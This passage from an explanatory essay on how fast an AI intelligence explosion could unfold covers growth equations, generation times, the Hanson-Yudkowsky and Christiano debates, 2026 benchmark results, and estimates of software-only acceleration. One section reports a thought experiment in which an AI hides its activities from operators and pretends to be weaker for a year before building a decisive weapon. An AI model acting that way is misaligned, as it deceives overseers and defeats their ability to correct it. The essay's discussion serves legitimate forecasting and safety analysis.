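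According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the forecast remained remarkably accurate until around 1993, when the population began to fall behind. The forecast's hyperbolic curve gives about 18 billion people ten years before the final date. 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report, puts the world population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion and quotes the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the growth rate had peaked by the early 1960s. The growth rate therefore began to fall soon after the forecast appeared, but the population stayed close to the curve for about another thirty years.

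The forecasters probably didn't expect a literal infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. Solomonoff likewise took the infinity in his model as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He expected a research community at least a hundred times larger within the 11 years, which was enough for his purposes.

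Kurzweil's critics have sometimes taken him more literally than he intended. In *Appendix L*, Bess considers his suggestion that progress would double in fourteen years, double again in seven, and so on, and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". Counted from 2000, the series would end in 2028, seventeen years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. But Ord reports that by 2003 Kurzweil was arguing for doubly exponential growth because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

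Ord answers the objection by saying that a model can be useful without being right forever. A hyperbola might describe AI well for only a few years before some limit takes over, and still cover an enormous range of capability.

The fact that growth can't reach infinity makes little difference to the length of a Singularity. If growth in the halving series stopped at a thousand-fold rise, the thirty-year period would be eleven days shorter, and if it stopped at sixteen-fold, less than two years shorter. A failure during the first few doublings would matter far more. The population forecast failed this early, about one doubling after von Foerster and his colleagues published it.

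### Faster than any exponential, with no final date

With the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a blow-up. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of equation. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A), which gives the speed of growth at each level of A. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the sum of these times, or the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date it approaches but never crosses, only if that integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because otherwise A would stop rising.

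A function can grow fast enough to outrun every exponential and still fail the condition. Ord's main example is A log A.

| Speed of growth, f(A) | How A rises | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | Doubly exponentially | No |
| A log A log(log A) | Triply exponentially | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
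| A² | Hyperbolically | Yes |

The difference between A log A and A² is easier to see in doubling times. Under A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as one, a half, a third and a quarter of the first. If the first doubling takes 15 years, the next ones take 7.5, 5, 3.75 and 3. These times fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the series has no final date. Output reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 44 years and a billion times after about 60. Under A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the series also begins with 15 and 7.5 years but is over by year 30. Because the first two doublings take the same time in both cases, an observer could not tell them apart after 22 years.

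Ord gets a total speed of A log A by imagining that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one is slightly more productive in a larger community, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. But he admits that the zone between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow in these equations, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. He would treat this zone as little more than a footnote if progress were perfectly continuous.

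### The time each round takes

Progress in AI comes in steps, because a better system has to exist before it can help build its successor, and building one takes time. Ord compares this to a microphone thirty metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI development, each step can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

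Growth that comes in steps of a fixed length cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each step adds. If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1 with time in years, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² only when it is complete, A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth. This is still very fast, but A is finite at any date because only a finite number of generations have finished, and each has added a finite amount.

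A blow-up therefore needs infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Generation times of one year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to two years, but the total for one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on is unlimited, so no blow-up occurs. Ord calls the requirement that the total be finite the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many stages of a journey. He proves that a blow-up occurs if and only if the generation times meet this condition and A rises without bound from one generation to the next.

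The second half of the requirement, that the improvements add up without limit, is surprisingly weak. Adding one unit per generation is enough, and even steadily smaller additions can be enough. But meeting one half doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord's theorem thus implies that an actual asymptote in his model depends almost entirely on how quickly the generations shorten, contrary to the usual intuition that an explosion comes from ever larger improvements.

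Generation time is the length of one round, while doubling time is how long A takes to double. A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If every round takes a year but the multiple grows without limit from round to round, the doubling time falls towards zero. This growth would be faster than any exponential, but A would still be finite at every date.

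Solomonoff's model can pass Ord's test, since faster computers make the digital researchers faster. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the process ends after four years. In practice, Ord notes, researchers have had to spend ever more labour and money on each improvement in chips, and factories can produce new generations of chips only so quickly.

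### What ends the acceleration

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might already be able to redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, in seconds. But if the model itself stays the same, such improvements probably run out quickly. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these times by a large factor, but Ord expects each to have some minimum.

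From this he derives a sequence he considers quite plausible. At first, people do the research and AI grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the time per generation shortens towards machine speed, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising, but growth continues. It is exponential again, and much faster than before, if each generation still improves AI by the same proportion, or linear if each adds only a fixed amount. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and flattens out.

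The ceiling could be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The first system might also pass on a weakness to its successors that stops their improvement early. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels.

A minimum generation time keeps the thirty-year series from reaching infinite output at year 30. Suppose that each round of improvement doubles output and that no round can take less than a year. The first four doublings still take 28 years, and after that output doubles once a year. It reaches a thousand times its starting level around year 34 and a million times around year 44. If the minimum is three months, these dates move to about year 30.5 and year 33. In both cases, the long early phase remains and is followed by a period of very fast exponential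 growth, whose length depends on the minimum and the ceiling.

Ord's argument for a minimum generation time is a judgement about engineering, and his theorem does not establish how short that minimum would be. If it were a few hours, people living through the change might not notice the difference between fast exponential growth and truly hyperbolic growth. He recommends requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, since so much depends on those times.

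Growth can be fast even without an asymptote. If AI sped up research ten-fold once, with no further acceleration, progress that would take thirty years at the human pace would take three, though the shape of the curve would be the same.

### A curve of what?

Under any of these models, early measurements can't settle how long a Singularity would last. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote, though many people would take it for the start of a hyperbola. Whether growth blows up depends on the whole curve, including the part that nobody has seen yet. Strong returns today are some evidence for an explosion, but a later slowdown could still prevent one.

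The shape also depends on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Switching between the two scales may change whether growth counts as exponential or faster, but it doesn't change whether a blow-up occurs, because when a number rises without limit, so does its logarithm.

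Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the machine is perfectly reliable, although its share of correct answers has only risen to 100 per cent. He gives a similar warning about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

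The thirty-year claim is about how unfamiliar life becomes, and a given rise in A doesn't produce a fixed amount of unfamiliarity. Kurzweil's unexplained billion-fold threshold has this problem. By Felten's count, the speed and capacity of computers doubled 33 times in about fifty years, a rise of roughly ten billion-fold. People who lived through it still went to work, grew old and recognised the world around them. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that a scientific community only a hundred times larger than today's could produce the equivalent of a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to nuclear weapons and digital computers, in a single year. Life would change much more under his hundred-fold increase than it did under the ten-billion-fold one, because he assumed that the inventions would reach everyone at once.

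Even the familiar stages of the halving series could change people's lives a lot or very little. A sixteen-fold rise in output might transform the life of a family that can't afford a doctor, while the next million-fold rise might go into computers that the family never sees. A single invention, such as a safe way to alter the brain, might also make people's lives unrecognisable in a year when output grew by 7 per cent.

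## Whether one AI system could jump ahead suddenly

The growth equations treat AI as a single quantity that rises across the whole field. Some people instead expect one system to go from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, while its rivals and the rest of the world hardly change. The long early phase that the thirty-year claim depends on would then never happen, or would end without warning.

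### Doubts from 1998

In 1998 a group of writers replied to Vinge, who had suggested that a superhuman intelligence might transform the world within months or even days. One of them, the philosopher Max More, doubted two assumptions: that superintelligence follows quickly once AI reaches human level, and that everything changes within weeks once superintelligence exists.

More accepted that an AI with human abilities could soon think faster than a person. But Vinge himself had pointed out that a very fast dog still can't play chess, and More thought a very fast human mind would have limits too. It would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would struggle with long chains of reasoning. People haven't found a way to make themselves much cleverer with human-level intelligence, even though large research communities can divide up problems that would take one person too long.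 Enormous gains in intelligence might therefore take years, decades or even centuries.

More also doubted that a superintelligence could change the outside world quickly, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would have to work mostly at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived. He also thought that one superintelligence would matter much less than millions. That is now a reason to expect faster change, because a developer with one capable model can run many copies at once.

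The economist Robin Hanson questioned the idea that an AI engineer could make itself 1 per cent smarter, then use the gain to find the next 1 per cent sooner, and so on. He thought the engineer would make the easy improvements first, so later ones would be harder. Small differences in difficulty greatly change how long the gains take. Suppose the first improvement takes a month, and a mind that is 1 per cent smarter works 1 per cent faster. If every improvement is equally hard, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite after 101 months, or a little over eight years. If each is 1 per cent harder than the last, every improvement takes a month and a thousand-fold gain takes 58 years. If each is 2 per cent harder, the same gain takes more than 7,000 years.

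Hanson's evidence was that average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating, and that computers had made chip engineers far more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips. Design tasks had become harder as the engineers improved. This is good evidence against an automatic explosion, but it leaves open what happens when the researchers are software, since no chip engineer of the 1990s could double his own working speed or copy himself.

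In the same exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of a sudden jump, described two stages. In the first, the earliest better-than-human minds disrupt society while progress accelerates, which he thought could last a generation. In the second, an AI that rewrites itself becomes far more capable, perhaps in a fraction of a second. Someone who expects a very abrupt jump can therefore also expect about thirty years of upheaval before it.

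### One team against everyone else

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses them to make further improvements, and keeps the results to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most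 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson argues that several things keep competitors close together. Information leaks, so rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the copied ideas easier to use. Firms also buy parts from one another, so one firm's success enriches its suppliers. A leader can still pull away if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices.

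This argument is about whether one AI system could get ahead of the rest, and it sets no minimum length for the transition. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes Hanson as saying that he disputed that one AI system would outgrow everything else, but never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. Thousands of systems that trade parts and knowledge could together transform the world quickly.

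In 1998 Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely on its own. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If it takes the whole world economy, Hanson's case is very strong, but if a small nation is enough, a developer with a few million copies of an expert AI system might already have enough specialists.

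Yudkowsky agreed that all of Hanson's factors mattered and added another, recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better computer mouse makes its inventor slightly more productive, while an AI that improves its own program becomes better at making the next improvement.

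### How a system might pull away

Yudkowsky restated his case in a 2021 conversation with Christiano, in which they tried to find out where they disagreed. His case starts with the claim that an AI could read its own source code, make a copy and try out changes on it, which people can't do with their brains.

Spare hardware could also let one system jump ahead, because developers who have a program that thinks well can give it a hundred times as many chips. Yudkowsky imagined that this would produce a brain a hundred times larger, which could run some thoughts 10,000 times faster. The enlarged system would then have more brainpower than the team that designed it, and could design a better one. This is most plausible if the program needs few chips to run and plenty of others are doing less valuable work. If the program already needs most of the chips its developer can get, a hundred-fold increase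 has to wait for new factories.

He also argued that past rates of progress depend as much on the researchers as on the problem. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the whole dispute, describes a partly hypothetical argument he had with Kurzweil. At the time, chips took about eighteen months to become twice as good. Yudkowsky asked whether minds that think a million times faster than people would still need eighteen months. If thinking were the only thing that took time, they would need 47 seconds. The essay adds that other inputs would limit the pace of progress at such speeds, which is close to More's objection.

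The last part of the case is that a single insight may unlock many abilities at once. A system might improve only modestly for years and then, with one change, become able to do almost everything. According to the essay, Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that the whole process would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main evidence for such an insight is biological. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that people have, but less than 10 per cent of the impact on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and people. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, and the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. AI developers can make larger changes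 in much less time. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2, released the year before.

The essay also uses the comparison to estimate how long the step would take. About seven million years of intermediate forms lie between chimpanzees and people, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, which began in the 1950s, went through the same stages in the same proportions, the equivalent step would take about a year. The essay rightly calls this comparison forced, but even taken at face value, it doesn't suggest that the step would take only days.

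Paul Christiano, whose output-doubling test defines a slow takeoff, replied that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gain little from being good at designing technology, so easy improvements in that ability could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally hires salespeople. AI companies want useful systems and would make any easy improvement as soon as they found it, so few large ones should remain.

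Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows that a small change in design can make a mind far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. A modest number of genetic changes turned an animal suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that could build a nuclear plant, although nothing in its evolution had rewarded nuclear physics. Christiano concedes that his reply is weaker when an average person is compared with John von Neumann, whose brain was roughly the same size, because evolution came closer to selecting people for technical ability.

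The comparison with evolution doesn't tell either side how long a Singularity would last. Christiano's reply explains how a jump could happen in evolution and not in AI, but it doesn't rule out an undiscovered improvement that would cause one in AI. The biological jump was also slower than it looks, because people with roughly modern brains lived for a very long time without farms or writing. Much of humanity's power came from knowledge that built up over generations. Language models begin with a large share of that knowledge, so an AI might make the same gains much faster, or part of the jump may already have happened.

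### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. He argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power.

Investors' incentives support this argument. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that still transformed the economy, and earned extraordinary profits in the meantime. The prospect of such profits should lead investors to fill any large gap between one generation of AI and the next. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at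 it.

The argument depends on weaker AI being useful in practice, and Yudkowsky thinks regulation and habit may prevent that. He has said that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because only the car needs government approval. He also pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when most of the delay comes from approval. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. On this view, most people would experience no early phase of abundance, even if AI improved smoothly in the laboratory for years.

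Christiano was never certain. The essay reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Smooth causes, sudden effects

Yudkowsky begins his reply to the continuity argument with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the neutron count shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the count grows by about the same factor, even though the two piles are almost identical. Similarly, an AI slightly below some threshold might be of little use for improving AI, while one slightly above it might start an intelligence explosion.

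The example is weaker evidence about speed than it seems, because crossing the threshold only makes growth continue. How fast it grows depends on how much each round adds and how long the round takes. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double, which is almost no time in a bomb or a reactor because neutron generations are extremely short. If a round of AI improvement took a day, the first doubling would take nearly two years and the 10,000 rounds would take 27 years.

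*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* raises a different objection. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI keeps its earlier improvements, so any AI that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense. The essay imagines Elon Musk as an immortal computer program with his present abilities, working on his own mind. He might need a year to find the first improvement, and the result then depends on whether the second takes more or less time.

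An AI that improves smoothly could still seem to jump ahead, because some thresholds lie in the world rather than in the AI. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has a good reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it otherwise, but one that can hide everything may misbehave. The essay gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs to reach 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker than it is for a year. From outside, its progress would seem to stall and then leap.

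A system's abilities can also change abruptly while its scores improve smoothly. After GPT-3 appeared, the researcher Matthew Barnett observed that it mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well models predict text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have known beforehand which score on that test would make a model useful. Christiano answered that if Yudkowsky disliked such measures, he should name one he cared about, such as jobs done or money earned, and Christiano would predict gradual progress on that too.

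### The record since 2020

The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their odds were so close that either result would be weak evidence. Later developments offer better tests.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5). Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model reached 167 in September 2026. The pace changed once, in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90 per cent faster than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Since then the score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year, without a sudden jump.

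Scores on single benchmarks have risen much less steadily. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Less than six months earlier, the best system had scored about half a per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a similar rise on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

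| Measure | Earlier best | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set of problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |

A score on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. That doesn't explain all of the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the odds of success rose more than 300-fold in under six months. But the benchmark was new, and Christiano had predicted that progress would be fastest on things that people had not yet spent much money on. The software around the model also affects the score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

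Yudkowsky was right that abilities can appear abruptly while the broad trend stays smooth, but so far none of these abrupt gains has put one developer far ahead of the rest. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 on 7 September. By the end of the month Anthropic led with 58, and Xiaomi reported 46.3 for a model that anyone can download. These scores fit Hanson's expectation of leaks and close rivals. They are weaker evidence about systems that companies keep private, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters (2026) described in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, because a public ranking would not show a large private lead.

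Investment has also grown in line with Christiano's expectations. In 2021 he expected spending on AI to reach trillions of dollars before the end of the process, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned spending rose to that figure from $410 billion the year before. Not all of this is for AI, but the two years together come to more than $1 trillion.

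As a rough calculation, suppose someone who expects a sudden jump thinks that AI's yearly revenue before the jump is equally likely to peak at any order of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, give figures from unnamed sources that add up to about $135 billion. Revenue has then passed through more than two-thirds of the range without a jump, which should shift the odds towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of about three. The usual objection is that people who expect a jump never made this prediction. They think that today's systems lack something essential, so the revenue from these systems is little evidence of what will happen when someone adds the missing piece.

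World output is still growing at its usual pace, so the four-year doubling that Christiano predicts has not begun. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the Singularity, so growth so far is consistent with both views.

### Why continuity does not mean decades

In 2021 Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. He said doubling the speed again might take six months, and the next doubling three. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would happen within a year, without any sudden jump.

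Continuous progress guarantees that intermediate stages exist, but they could be short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a progression in which AI does 1 per cent of the work of building new AI, then 2, 5, 50 and finally 100 per cent. A developer could pass through these stages in twenty years or in two. Yudkowsky made the same point when he complained that "before" in Christiano's argument seemed to mean five years before, when it might mean five days.

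GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 41 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which has recently risen by 14 points a year. If superintelligence were equally far beyond human-level AI, getting there would take about three years at that pace. A thirty-year transition at the same pace would have to cover 420 points, about ten times as far. Nobody knows the real distance, or whether the index would still mean much at that level, and progress could slow down. But the transition would take thirty years only if the distance were much larger or progress much slower, and smooth progress doesn't imply either.

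Christiano did name one situation in which he would expect a sudden takeoff. People might be unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing. This is a problem for the thirty-year sequence if it relies on people keeping AI from designing its successors. If chips and knowledge kept accumulating in the meantime, years of postponed progress could happen within months of lifting the restriction. Limiting the supply of chips as well would make the jump smaller.

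## AI research done by AI: how fast software alone could go

Software could improve faster than anything else in a Singularity, because a better training method can run on chips that a developer already owns. In a software-only explosion, AI research done by AI keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays about constant. If such an explosion took only months, the long early phase in the thirty-year claim would probably depend on people deliberately holding AI back.

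### One round of research

A round of AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to how a model learns. Someone writes the code and runs a small experiment. If the result looks good, the team tries the idea at a larger scale, and the best ideas go into the next big training run. The developer then tests the new model and uses it in the next round.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the computing power goes to one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does one small training run a week, with even smaller trial runs in between to find mistakes. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

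| Step | What faster thinking can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Nearly all of it, once AI can judge which ideas are promising | Waiting for earlier results |
| Write the code | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Run the experiment | Planning it, finding mistakes, stopping it early | Computation |
| Train the next model | Designing a more efficient run | Computation, often for months |
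| Test the model | Writing the tests and studying the answers | Running the model on long tasks, and any checks that people do themselves |

Speeding up one step of AI research has a limited effect on the overall speed. If coding takes half of each round, making it a hundred times faster makes the round only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. That half is then a weak link, a necessary step that limits the overall speed because nobody has sped it up.

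Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI that finishes coding tasks thirty times faster than a company's best engineer. The company could run thirty copies for every human researcher using 5 per cent of its computing power. They guess that coding would go about a hundred times faster and research as a whole about five times faster.

Even a five-fold gain requires the company to reorganise its work. At present, giving one team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the company could put all its chips on the most promising project and start each experiment as soon as the last one ended. It could also run smaller experiments and catch more mistakes before they wasted a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply rough guesses for each of these gains,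 get about six, and settle on five.

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates these two opposing effects with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month.

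Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and the chips can then run four. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long, and the infinite series of doublings ends eight months after the start. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles.

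Eth and Davidson summarise the contest with the ratio described earlier, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if this ratio exceeds 1. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful work, or when AI has gained abilities as valuable as that increase.

How long a Singularity lasts also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that fully automating AI research would cut this to a month or two. They reason that the chips needed to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably many millions within a few years. But the first AIs to do this research might be very slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies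 would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

The following table applies their simple model to a thousand-fold improvement in software. It assumes that the ratio stays constant and that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Ratio | Each doubling compared with the last | Thousand-fold rise if the first doubling takes one month | Thousand-fold rise if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
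| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years | About 510 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | 27 years |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months | 16 months |

Software progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing down. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about thirty-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this to a year of today's progress from software and hardware together. The next thirty-fold improvement takes almost four years. Without an initial leap in speed, a thousand-fold improvement at the same ratio takes most of thirty years.

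### Estimating the ratio

Researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing how quickly software has improved in the past with how quickly the research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list its estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Tadepalli cites a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

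These figures mostly measure efficiency, or how much computing power a given result takes. They leave out new abilities and some improvements that multiply one another, such as a better training method combined with better software around the finished model. Eth and Davidson think each omission might justify raising the ratio by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power was also growing during the period of historical progress.

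Acceleration is likely under the first range and uncertain under the second. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and either is large enough to change the conclusion. The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of effort, because their average ability may rise or fall as a field grows.

Eth and Davidson expect the ratio to fall eventually, whatever it is today, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much. They see no reason for that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research. People still gain from specialisation and larger communities, and the first such AI would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood.

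### Scarce chips for experiments

The computing power available for experiments grew enormously over the years the estimates are based on. If that growth drove most of the software progress, freezing the number of chips would prevent most further gains. More AI researchers could propose more ideas, but they would have no additional computing power to test them.

A fixed number of chips may also make new algorithms harder to find. When developers move to larger models, they can look for algorithms that nobody could use at a smaller scale, so each increase in scale may bring new easy discoveries. Without more chips, these would run out, and later discoveries would be harder than past progress suggests.

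Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. They add that large experiments may be less necessary than they seem, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also put more thought into choosing experiments and do more work on prompts and the software around a model, which takes comparatively little computation.

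Whether these replies succeed depends largely on how well small experiments can replace large ones. Imagine a company with enough chips for ten full-sized experiments a month, each using all the chips for three days. After some progress, an experiment that was full-sized a few years earlier might take only minutes, so the company could run thousands of them. But it could still run only ten experiments a month that used all its chips for three days. If researchers can identify good ideas only through experiments of that size, adding more researchers would barely help.

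According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power range from hardly at all to fairly easily. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who were asked how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60 per cent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for leading AI companies, whose work needs more computing power, and to about 22 per cent if computing power were cut to a thirtieth.

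They use that last figure to estimate what happens if everyone at a company thinks thirty times faster. For each hour of thinking, the researchers would have only a thirtieth of the computing power they have now. They would therefore progress at 22 per cent of the thirty-fold speed, or about seven times faster than today. If computation were a strict limit, a thirtieth of it would mean a thirtieth of the progress per hour of thought, and the company would gain nothing. A poll of six people is very weak evidence for deciding between a seven-fold speed-up and none.

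Eth and Davidson count the copies of an AI that a developer could run on the chips it had used for training, but those chips can't train the next model at the same time. The developer has to divide them between running AI researchers, doing experiments and training new models, and the best division would probably change as each job became more or less of a bottleneck.

### Waiting for the next model

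Training a leading model can occupy large data centres for months. If every improvement required training a new model, even a huge number of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a training run takes two months and research makes training thirty times more efficient. The developer could cut the next run to a third of the length, twenty days, and still have a ten-fold gain left for a more powerful model. If this happened every round, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, about a week and so on, for a total of three months. Developers could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

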